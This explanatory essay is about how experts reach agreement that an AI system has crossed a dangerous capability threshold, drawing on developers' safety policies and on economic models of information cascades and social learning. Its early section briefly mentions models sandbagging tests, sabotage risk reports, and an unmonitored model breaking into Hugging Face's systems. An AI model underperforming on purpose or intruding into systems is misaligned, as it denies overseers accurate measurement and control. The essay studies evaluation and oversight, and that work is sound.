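# How experts come to agree that an AI system has crossed a dangerous capability threshold

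## What has to be judged, and by whom

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a company or government has said stronger safeguards or limits become necessary. Developers name the ability before any model has it, which lets them debate early what to do. When a new model arrives, the only question left should be the factual one of whether it has the ability. That question is harder to answer than it looks, and the people who answer it mostly work for the company that built the model.

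METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has compared the safety policies of twelve developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds first among the elements the policies share. The three oldest policies are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024.

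### Three thresholds and three frameworks

Biology is the clearest example. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets one threshold at AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and then use them. A model reaches a higher threshold, for new weapons, when a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

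Anthropic's table of thresholds does not include cyberattacks, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does cover them. It sets two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. One way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to find flaws and build working zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws not yet known to the software's makers) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention.

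Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. Progress compounds, so doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective scale. A year at double the rate brings 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

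The consequences of crossing a threshold vary by company and have changed over time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if its rivals do not. Under a rule OpenAI wrote in April 2025, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document containing this rule because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety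 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and adds Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. Governments have mostly built on company documents like this one. GovAI traces parts of the European Union's AI Act and of California's and New York's AI laws to them.

### Ability, test result, determination and belief

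People who say that a model "has crossed the line" may mean that it can do the dangerous thing, that it scored above some mark on a test, that the company has formally decided it is over the threshold, or that most experts in the field think it is. Often only some of these are true of a given model.

Testers can't observe an ability directly. They see what a model does with the tools, instructions and number of attempts they give it, and a determined user can sometimes get more out of it. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had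 not been monitoring one of its unreleased models because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In 2026 that model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Someone also has to decide whether a test result means that a model has crossed a threshold. When Google released a preview of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in spring 2025, it reported that the model had passed its early-warning mark for cyberattack. Google concluded that a later version might reach the critical level within months, but not that this one had. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where the threshold lay and whether the model had crossed it.

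Each company has its own process for making a determination, the formal decision on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. At Anthropic, internal specialists draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, usually learn of it afterwards. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders makes recommendations, company leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Google DeepMind added a governance section to its framework in April 2026, but the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* described the section as thin and the framework as still dependent on internal judgment.

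Outside experts may disagree with a determination in either direction. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a good deal of unpublished data, whereas most experts form their views from company announcements, the few outside reviews, and one another. Unlike a determination, the general view among experts has no date or author, so somebody has to reconstruct it from surveys and public statements.

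### Rule-out tests and what happens when models pass them

Much of the testing behind these decisions uses rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below the threshold but not that it is above it. Suppose that helping a novice build a biological weapon requires the ability to spot errors in a laboratory procedure. If a model cannot spot the errors, it is below the threshold and the testers can stop. If it can, the testers have learned only that it has one of the many skills the task requires.

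Such tests take little effort to run, and they worked well while models were weak. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* relied on the same logic when it allowed ordinary safeguards for a model whose abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Once models improve enough that they all score near the top, the test is saturated. It no longer tells models apart or shows that any of them is below the threshold, but it doesn't show that any of them is dangerous either.

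In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for AI research. But it wrote that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those judgments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

A developer can go further and adopt a cannot-rule-out standard, under which the stronger safeguards apply once it can no longer show that a model is below the threshold. Under the older reading, someone must demonstrate danger before anything happens. The cannot-rule-out standard seems plainly better for abilities that could kill very large numbers of people, since a conclusive demonstration of danger might be the disaster itself. But it makes a developer's announcements less informative. A company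 may say it "cannot rule out" a crossing whether its model has barely outgrown the tests or is far past the threshold, so the statement is not a finding of danger. The standard also gives a developer that dislikes the safeguards a reason to build a harder test, which may be good science or may be a way to delay.

### Thresholds written in words

Even with better tests, people would have to interpret the wording of the thresholds. OpenAI's High level in biology requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice. This assistance is called uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. A trial can measure uplift but can't establish how much of it is meaningful. The amount of uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares the novice with one who has every tool that was available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has no stated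 baseline, and its threshold for new ones suggests a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model that adds little to what chatbots already offered in 2025 could therefore count as providing large or trivial uplift, depending on the baseline.

The cyberattack threshold is loose in the same way. It leaves open how many systems count as "many" and whether a system is still hardened if its owner has missed a month of updates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) restates the Critical level for general readers and changes "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". The two phrases are close in meaning, but a person who picks the target and arranges the access has intervened without guiding each step.

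Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It defends this approach as flexible, which has some merit given how quickly a named test can saturate. But the wording of the thresholds also changes. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified its AI-research threshold after readers noticed that "doubling" could refer either to progress or to productivity, and in May it revised the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to both since the previous report. Two experts may therefore disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold only because they have different versions of it in mind.

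### Three dates

Whether experts are slow to recognise a crossing depends on three dates. The first is when the system has the ability, the second is when the evidence would justify that judgment if someone put all of it together, and the third is when most experts hold the judgment. The wait between the first and second dates is a shortcoming of testing, and better tests would shorten it. From here on, "lag" means the time between the second and third dates, when experts collectively have the evidence they need but most do not yet hold the judgment.

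A group of experts can have enough evidence between them to conclude that a model is over a threshold without any one of them knowing it. Suppose three experts each start out thinking this is 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each then receives evidence the others cannot see. One has unpublished test scores, another has watched novices work with the model, and the third has investigated a security breach. Suppose also that each piece of evidence is three times as likely to turn up if the model is over the threshold as if it is not, and that the three pieces are independent of one another. Each expert alone moves to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%, and would still say "probably not". If they pool their evidence, they multiply the starting odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which gives 27 to 4, or about 87%.

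The second date is hard to fix, partly because nobody does the pooling in practice and partly because "suffices" depends on a standard of proof. In the example above, the evidence would be enough for a reader who acts at 80% but not for one who wants 95%. Hindsight does not reliably help either. METR examined Anthropic's July models months later, with access that few outsiders get, and could say only that a crossing was plausible. Some definitions also require a wait. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement requires a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, so the evidence cannot be complete until those months have passed. Anyone who claims that experts lagged by so many weeks or years therefore has to choose a second date and justify that choice.

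Judgment can also come before the evidence. Anthropic's AI-research threshold covers progress the company expects as well as progress it observes. In November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on future models, while stating, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. Declaring a threshold met early may be sensible caution, but experts can also agree early because they have misread a test or trusted one another too much. If the ability never arrives, their agreement was an error, and there is no lag to measure.

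Anyone who relies on such judgments faces three questions. Do experts recognise a crossing later than their pooled evidence would justify, and if so, by how much? When they agree, often suddenly, is it because of new evidence or because they see other experts changing their minds? And which procedures keep each expert's judgment independent, so that a tenth opinion adds that expert's own evidence instead of repeating the other nine?

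## Models of learning from other people's conclusions

The three experts in the example above each put the chance of a crossing at 43%, so each would answer "probably not". A fourth expert who heard only those answers would learn nothing from them, although the three experts' combined evidence supports a probability of 87%. Economists have studied this kind of information loss since the early 1990s. In their models, people hold private signals (evidence that others cannot see) and learn from one another by watching what each person chooses. Most of the models assume that everyone reasons perfectly and wants only to be right, so vanity and fear for one's reputation play no part in the failures below, though they may well make such failures worse in real life.

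### How a cascade starts

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that rational people can copy earlier choices regardless of their own evidence. The second paper named this an informational cascade. Once a cascade begins, later choices reveal nothing about the evidence of the people making them.

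Their simplest case applies easily to experts judging an AI system. Suppose there is an even chance that the system has crossed a threshold. Each expert privately receives one signal, positive or negative, that is right 70% of the time and independent of the other experts' signals. The experts speak in a fixed order and hear every earlier answer. An expert says yes if she thinks a crossing is more than 50% likely, says no if she thinks it is less likely than that, and tosses a coin if she thinks it is exactly 50% likely.

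Each expert uses Bayes' rule to update the odds that the system has crossed the threshold. She multiplies them by the probability of her evidence if it has crossed, divided by the probability of that evidence if it has not. This ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, for a positive signal and 3/7 for a negative one.

The first expert follows her signal, so everyone can tell from her answer what she saw. If she says yes and the second expert's signal is also positive, his odds are 7/3 × 7/3, or 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%, and he says yes too. If his signal is negative instead, it cancels hers exactly and he tosses a coin.

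Suppose the third expert has heard two yeses. The first must have come from a positive signal, but the second may have come from the coin. If the system has crossed the threshold, the probability of two yeses is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595. If it has not, the probability is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195. Two yeses therefore give odds of 0.595/0.195, about 3.05 to 1, or 75%. If the third expert's own signal is negative, her odds fall to 3.05 × 3/7, about 1.31 to 1, or 57%. That is still above 50%, so she says yes against her own evidence. She would also say yes with a positive signal. The fourth expert can work this out, so he learns nothing from her answer and faces the same calculation she did, as does every expert after him.

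If the first two experts both say no, a cascade starts in the other direction. If they disagree, their signals cancel and the third expert is in the same position as the first. A pair disagrees 21% of the time, so the chance that no cascade has started after ten experts is 0.21⁵, less than one in 2,000.

After a real crossing, each new pair starts a correct cascade with probability 0.595 and a wrong one with probability 0.195. If it starts neither, the process repeats with the next pair. The share of runs that end in a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or 24.7%. For signals of accuracy *p*, this share is (2 − *p*)(1 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

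A lone expert would be right 70% of the time, so listening to everyone who spoke earlier raises accuracy by only five points. If 25 experts had instead shared their signals and gone with the majority, they would have been right 98% of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, calculate that such a chain achieves less than half of the possible gain, however accurate the signals are. At 70% accuracy, it achieves under a fifth.

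A group is less accurate when its first speaker is slightly better informed than the rest. If the first expert's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second expert follows her when their signals disagree, because hers is more reliable, instead of tossing a coin. Everyone after him follows her too, and the group is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which would reduce this effect.

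### A rare crossing and a high bar

An even prior chance of a crossing is high for most thresholds. Suppose instead that the prior chance is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and that signals are 80% accurate. A positive signal multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a negative one divides them by 4. As before, an expert says yes only if they put the chance of a crossing above 50%.

If the first expert's signal is positive, her odds are 4 to 9, or 31%. If it is negative, they are 1 to 36, or about 3%. She says no in both cases, which is correct given what she knows, but the second expert learns nothing from her answer. He still puts the probability at 10% before looking at his own signal, so he also says no whichever signal he gets. A hundred experts could follow, eighty of them with positive signals, and all hundred would say no. In this case the cascade begins with the first expert, and the lag doesn't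 end unless something else happens.

The evidence for a yes would be easy to collect. If the group pools five signals and *k* are positive, the odds of a crossing are 4 raised to the power (2*k* − 5), divided by 9. Three positives give odds of 4/9, or a probability of 31%, and four give odds of 64/9, or 88%. The group therefore says yes when at least four signals are positive. It would detect a real crossing with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.737, and when there was no crossing it would raise a false alarm with probability 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.007.

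A lower bar helps even if the experts go on speaking in turn. Suppose they say yes above 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The first expert now says yes with a positive signal (31%) and no with a negative one (3%), so her answer reveals what she saw. What follows depends on how far the positive signals revealed so far outnumber the negative ones:

- At a lead of two, the odds are 16 to 9. One negative signal would reduce them only to 31%, still above the bar, so everyone says yes from then on.
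- At minus one, the odds are 1 to 36. One positive signal would raise them only to 10%, below the bar, so everyone says no from then on.

Between those two points, each answer still reveals a signal. Let *a* be the chance of ending in yes from the start, and *b* the same chance once the lead is one. After a crossing, *a* = 0.8*b* and *b* = 0.8 + 0.2*a*, which gives *a* = 0.64/0.84, or 76%. Without a crossing, signals are positive 20% of the time, so *a* = 0.2*b* and *b* = 0.2 + 0.8*a*, which gives *a* = 0.04/0.84, or just under 5%.

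| How the experts decide | Yes after a real crossing | Yes without one |
|---|---|---|
| In turn, yes above 50% | 0% | 0% |
| In turn, yes above 20% | 76% | 5% |
| Five pooled signals, yes above 50% | 74% | 0.7% |
| Five pooled signals, yes above 20% | 94% | 6% |

With the 20% bar, five pooled signals detect a crossing more often than a chain of any length, with about the same rate of false alarms. The chain does worse because it stops using new evidence early. After a real crossing, only about two experts, on average, reveal anything about their own signals before a cascade begins. In one such case in five, the first expert's signal is wrong, so she says no and everyone after her does too, whatever their own signals.

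### What changes when experts state probabilities

Suppose five experts announce, in turn, the probability that the threshold has been crossed. If their signals are positive, positive, negative, positive and positive, they announce 31%, 64%, 31%, 64% and 88%. Each expert can tell from the change between figures whether the new signal was positive or negative, so the last figure matches what a reader who saw all five signals would conclude. If the experts had instead answered yes or no, with a 50% bar for yes, all five would have said no.

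Stated probabilities work because each person's signal changes the answer they give. A wider choice of answers is not enough on its own. In Banerjee's model, people can choose any point on a line but gain only if they pick exactly the right one. Someone who has a signal and sees another person's choice may therefore copy that choice exactly, even when her own signal points to a different point nearby.

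A coarse scale can be worse than a plain yes or no. Suppose again that signals are 70% accurate and the prior is even, but that experts choose among 0, ½ and 1 and receive a penalty equal to the square of their error. An expert who follows her signal to 0 or 1 expects a penalty of 0.3, while the middle answer always gives a penalty of (½)² = 0.25. Every expert therefore chooses ½, and no one learns anything from the others' answers. In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues found that offering five evenly spaced answers instead of three would cut the typical final error from 0.5 to under 0.2. But when signals were only 51% accurate, even 49 answers did no better than three. A committee that rates a danger as low, medium or high may therefore lose the weak, scattered evidence that it most needs to combine.

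### How a small public result can overturn agreement

A cascade is more fragile than it looks. Bikhchandani and colleagues made this a central point of their 1992 paper, showing that one public result no better than a single expert's evidence can break a cascade of any length. In the 70% example, a run of yeses supports odds of only about 3 to 1, however many experts have joined it. Suppose someone publishes an independent negative result that is right 70% of the time. This multiplies the odds by 3/7, to 1.31 to 1. The next expert with a negative signal multiplies them by 3/7 again, gets a 36% probability that the threshold has been crossed, and says no.

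The effect is more striking when a high bar has kept everyone answering no. With the 10% prior and the 50% bar, publishing a single positive result that is right 80% of the time raises the shared starting point only to 31%. But an expert who privately holds a positive signal now reaches 64% and says yes, while one with a negative signal falls to 10% and says no. The arithmetic is then the same as with the 20% bar, so if the crossing is real, the experts settle permanently on yes 76% of the time, usually after only a few have spoken.

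In this model, an outside observer would see the experts agree for a long time that the system had not crossed the threshold, then suddenly agree that it had after one modest test result. The experts responded both to the result and to one another. The result let a few of them reveal evidence they had held all along, and the rest followed.

Agreement can also arrive suddenly if experts choose when to speak. Bikhchandani and colleagues' review describes a 1997 model by Zhang in which everyone can wait to see what others do, but loses something by waiting. After a long silence, the best-informed person speaks first because they have the least to gain from waiting. The others immediately follow, so the unanimous view rests on one person's signal.

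Even the possibility that the facts have changed can break a cascade. In one of the 1992 paper's examples, signals are 90% accurate and the right answer has a 5% chance of switching after a hundred people have chosen. The group's behaviour then reverses more than 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the right answer does. This matters for AI thresholds because each new release might change the right answer.

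A cascade is fragile only if people know how little evidence it contains. If they treat every yes as an independent finding, a long run of yeses makes them increasingly certain, and a small public result no longer changes their minds. The 2021 review describes a model by Bohren in which people underestimate how often others have copied, and the group can become sure of the wrong answer. Experiments can test whether real people make this mistake.

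### Decisive evidence and slow learning

In the examples so far, every signal has a fixed, modest strength, so the group's opinion soon outweighs any one expert's evidence. Smith and Sørensen removed that limit in a 2000 paper. They called signals unbounded if, however confident the group is, there is some chance that the next person receives evidence strong enough to outweigh the group's opinion. When people share the same aims and see all earlier choices, they eventually reach the truth if and only if signals are unbounded.

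The "if" holds because public belief cannot get stuck short of certainty. If it did, each new expert would still have some fixed chance of holding evidence strong enough to make her disagree, so each answer would carry some information. An endless series of such answers would push belief to certainty.

Some evidence about AI thresholds might come close to this ideal. A system that broke into many well-defended networks unaided would leave little room for argument about its ability to carry out cyberattacks. But as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in their review, no data can distinguish a world where overwhelming evidence is extremely rare from one where it never occurs. A guarantee that the group will eventually reach the right conclusion is also of little use without some idea of how long that will take.

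In *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning*, Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017) calculated how quickly confidence grows as more people make choices. They measured confidence by the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. Confidence grows in proportion to the number of people if they can see one another's signals, but always more slowly if they see only one another's choices.

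How much slower this learning is depends on how often strong signals occur. If signals follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), confidence eventually grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of people. By that formula, doubling the confidence reached after 100 people would take 100⁴ people, or 100 million. People always settle on the right answer eventually, but long stretches of error are common enough that the average time until the last mistake is infinite. If very strong signals are more common than in a normal distribution, stretches of error end sooner and the average time becomes finite.

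### Experts who revise their answers

In all of these models each person speaks only once. This is an obvious weakness, because real experts hear more, think again and change their minds. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) models a group whose members can revise their answers over indefinitely many rounds. In each round, every member receives a new private signal, chooses an answer and then sees what everyone else chose.

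The group reaches the truth, but adding members hardly speeds it up. With normally distributed signals, a group of any size whose members see only each other's answers eventually learns more slowly than four people who share their signals. The answers of a group of *n* people convey at most a fraction 4/*n* of their private information, which is at most 4% for a hundred people.

An early consensus causes the delay. Once everyone has given the same answer for a while, each member needs strong evidence to disagree, and the others' continued agreement counts as further evidence for the consensus. Harel and colleagues proved that if a wrong consensus lasts long enough, every member's private evidence will almost certainly point strongly to the right answer. All of them still give the wrong answer, even though they are reasoning correctly.

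This result concerns the very long run, so the paper also examines early rounds. It holds the group's total evidence per round fixed and divides it among more and more people. For any given number of rounds, almost everyone in a large enough group sticks with the first round's majority, which is right at most 84% of the time. If the members pooled their evidence instead, they would be right 98% of the time after four rounds. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (2021) extends the limit on learning speed to people who see only their neighbours' choices.

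Being able to revise a conclusion is thus a weaker safeguard than it appears. It saves people from error when they change their minds in response to new data, but helps little when they keep exchanging verdicts without showing their evidence.

### When a community stops testing

The natural remedy is to share results as well as conclusions. Even that can fail when people's beliefs determine what they investigate. Zollman showed this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, using a model from the economists Bala and Goyal.

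Zollman imagines four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each tests the treatment they think is better, and only tests of the new one reveal anything about it. The new treatment is in fact better, but the two researchers who try it both get slightly discouraging results, each 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better. Once all four have seen both results, their beliefs fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four now favor the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again or discovers the mistake. Both researchers would get such unlucky results 16% of the time. If the most hopeful researcher had seen only her own result, her belief would have fallen only to about 56%, and she would have run another experiment.

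Zollman then simulated larger groups in which each researcher saw either only two neighbours' results or everyone's. The sparsely connected groups found the better treatment more often, but the fully connected ones were faster. He also simulated every possible network of up to six people and found much the same trade-off. Misleading results spread more slowly through a sparse network, so a few people keep working on the unpopular option for longer.

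The effect depends on special conditions. Zollman's two treatments succeeded 50% and 50.1% of the time, so telling them apart was extremely hard. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) varied these numbers. With six researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, raising the better treatment's success rate to 51% reduced the sparse network's advantage to about two percentage points, and raising it to 53% eliminated the advantage. The advantage grew when researchers collected less data per round. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that limiting communication is poor general advice, because a community rarely knows whether its problem is hard enough for this to help, and on easier problems it only slows learning. They agreed that a community should keep considering several possibilities for a while. Writers on these networks often illustrate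 this point with the slow acceptance of a bacterial cause for stomach ulcers, though later research disputes that reading of the case.

The hard conditions could arise for AI if only a few groups run small studies of an ability that raises success rates slightly. Rule-out tests could create a similar trap, since a developer that has placed a system below a threshold may stop looking for evidence that it is above it. But the trap is less complete for AI, because users continue to produce evidence whatever the developer believes, and the next system prompts new tests.

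### Shared data, partial reasons

A fair objection to the cascade models is that real experts publish data and argue about reasons, which the models do not allow. If every signal in these models is made public, cascades on the wrong answer disappear, so the simple cascade model is a poor description of a published test that anyone can rerun. It fits better where much of the evidence is confidential, as it was when METR reviewed unpublished data from Anthropic.

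Wrong cascades still form, and can last forever, when people share only some of their private information. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a variant in their review in which this happens even though each person learns the private signal of the person immediately before her, as well as all earlier choices. It also happens if people can ask a predecessor exactly what she believes but have to spend a little time or money to do so, because at some point the predecessor's choice is informative enough that asking no longer seems worthwhile.

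Gathering evidence also takes effort, and in the simplest cascade model even a tiny amount of effort is enough to stop everyone but the first expert from doing it. The second expert knows that a single signal of his own could at most create a tie with the first expert's answer, so he gains nothing by gathering one and copies her instead. Everyone after him does the same. A real threshold evaluation can take weeks of specialists' time. An expert who doesn't run one because a respected group already has is behaving sensibly, but her agreement adds no evidence to that group's finding.

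Shared data is a further problem, and stating probabilities does not solve it. Suppose five experts have all read the same positive test report, and each announces 31%. Someone who treats the five announcements as independent evidence multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 4 five times and arrives at more than 99%. The right answer is still 31%, because the report is only one signal. Harel and colleagues argue more generally that many correlated signals can carry less information than a few independent ones.

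The same mistake can build up along a chain. The 2021 review describes a model by Eyster and Rabin in which each person treats every earlier opinion as independent, although the later opinions already include the earlier ones. The fifth expert ends up counting the first expert's signal eight times. Listeners therefore need to know what each probability is based on, as well as the probability itself.

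Talking until everyone agrees doesn't fully solve the problem either. Economists have proved that two rational people who start from the same prior and keep telling each other their probabilities will end up with the same number, but that number may not reflect everything they know. Suppose an apparent ability is real if two laboratories' results match and not otherwise. The results are independent, and each was equally likely to be positive or negative. Two experts who have each seen a different laboratory's result will both say 50% and have no reason to revise, although sharing the results would settle the question.

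Experts also differ in how much evidence they want before they say a system has crossed a threshold. If nobody knows how high each expert's bar is, it is hard to tell whether a no reflects weak evidence or a high bar. But the variety can also help, because people with low bars keep revealing their signals after the others have stopped. In a model by Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers, a wide enough spread of preferences prevents cascades altogether.

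A few people who judge alone can have the same effect. In a 2011 model by Acemoglu and colleagues, which the review also covers, the *n*th speaker hears nobody else with probability 1/*n* and otherwise hears everyone who spoke earlier. On average, only about seven of the first thousand speakers judge alone. Such speakers keep adding independent evidence, so the probability that a later speaker is right approaches 1, even though no single signal is strong.

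## Why experts may stay silent and then agree suddenly

In the cascade models, everyone says what they conclude, so if all the experts answer no, they all believe no, however much contrary evidence they hold between them. A real expert who thinks a system has crossed a threshold may keep quiet because speaking up might make her look foolish or embarrass her employer. A group of such experts looks just like a cascade from outside, but the group can change its public answer without anyone learning anything new about the system.

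### The fire-alarm argument

The best-known version of this idea in AI is in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky wanted to know what would make people start preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a system that can do any mental work people can.

Yudkowsky cites a 1968 experiment in which students in a room filling with smoke usually reported it if they were alone but usually sat still if others were present. He attributes this to pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each wrongly thinks the others do not. Nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone looks calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

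He then argues that people misread their own hesitation. They think they doubt that there is a fire, when they are really worried about how others will react. He imagines someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years and finds that too uncertain to act on. If she would happily act once everyone else gave the same figure and agreed on the response, her hesitation did not come from doubt about the technology.

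On this account, a fire alarm works by making it socially safe to leave. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else hears it too, which is called common knowledge.

Yudkowsky's last premise is that no AI result short of AGI will serve this purpose, because people will be able to argue about every one. When a machine does something impressive, observers learn partly that AI has advanced and partly that the task was easier than they thought. He says they learned mostly the latter when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Leading researchers have said they will believe AGI is near when they can see how to build it, or when their own work stops feeling difficult, and he expects neither to happen until the very end. He concludes that anyone who waits for concern to become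 respectable will wait too long.

Yudkowsky also doubted that confident statements that AGI was far off were based on any real model of progress. At one conference, most members of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

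The premise about AI results is the easiest to overstate. A reader commenting on *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models* objected that someone can respond to any achievement by deciding that the task was easy, and that a person who always does so will never learn that AI is advancing. Yudkowsky does not explain away every achievement like this. He thought the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo program at Go mostly showed that general techniques reached further than expected.

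### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, answered him in *Beyond fire alarms*. She agreed with about half of the essay but not with its account of alarms. People often ignore real alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats while an alarm rang. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

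Grace thinks that when fire alarms do work, they mostly wake people up or warn those who have seen no smoke. In schools and dormitories, alarms also carry the institution's authority, so a student who walks out is following a rule and need not look afraid. An alarm also gives a nervous person a reason to cite besides her own judgment. Each of these effects can be stronger or weaker, and none requires a single moment when everyone becomes free to act.

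Grace herself thinks concern builds gradually, as when someone casually asks whether anyone else smells smoke, a second person sniffs and agrees, and a third goes to look. She thinks concern about the ozone layer grew this way, with small groups of worried people investigating before the US National Academy of Sciences published a report in 1976. That report seems to have led several countries to ban the chemicals responsible. In her view, social pressure slows this process but does not stop it.

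She also questions whether fear of looking frightened is the right explanation. Many acts that involve no danger feel just as hard, such as correcting a professor's equation in front of a class. Another explanation she finds plausible is that walking out amounts to asking the others to follow, which is humiliating if nobody does. The two explanations make different predictions about someone who announces that they are going outside because they are unreasonably cautious. If the obstacle is shame about fear, this should be harder than leaving silently, because it admits to fear. Grace's intuition is that it would be easier, because it also makes clear that nobody need follow.

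Groups may judge danger better than a lone person who is inclined to panic. Social pressure can also produce too much alarm, because once a worry belongs to a recognised camp, people in that camp win approval for voicing it.

Grace accepts a weaker form of Yudkowsky's premise about how people behave in company. She guesses that pressures against showing fear are somewhat stronger overall than pressures towards it. In her account, common knowledge is one of several ways in which alarms help. She was agnostic about whether an AI result could ever act as an alarm, but the question matters less if people can become concerned without one. The release of ChatGPT fits fairly well with her view that concern builds gradually. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, some people thought the release had some features of an alarm, because it raised public awareness and much more attention to AI safety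 followed. Grace most firmly rejects Yudkowsky's advice to act without waiting for a clear signal. She would have people correct for the bias against showing fear and keep reading the evidence.

Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. She suggests choosing measurable benchmarks before social pressures set in, and getting authoritative agreement on what to do when AI reaches them. Capability thresholds come close to what she suggests. An employee can ask whether a model has crossed one without seeming timid, because the company's policy already requires someone to ask. That protection weakens when tests saturate, because someone must then rely on personal judgment again.

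### Being wrong alone

A reputation for bad judgment lasts longer than embarrassment and can end a career. Keynes wrote in 1936 that it is better for one's reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) modelled this idea with managers who copy one another's investments and ignore substantial private information. This is bad for society but rational for managers who care about how the labour market rates them.

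A version with experts shows why company matters. Suppose half of all experts are good, with signals that are right 90% of the time, and half are poor, with signals no better than a coin toss. Nobody knows who is which, including the experts themselves. Two good experts always get the same signal, because they find the same telling evidence, and are therefore sometimes misled together. All other signals are independent. There is an even chance that a system has crossed a threshold, two experts answer in turn, and the truth later comes out. If the audience takes both answers as sincere, it gives the second expert these chances of being good:

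| Second expert's answer | Same as the first expert's | Different from the first expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 66% | 60% |
| Wrong | 33% | 7% |

She began at 50%. Being wrong alone is so damaging because two good experts never disagree.

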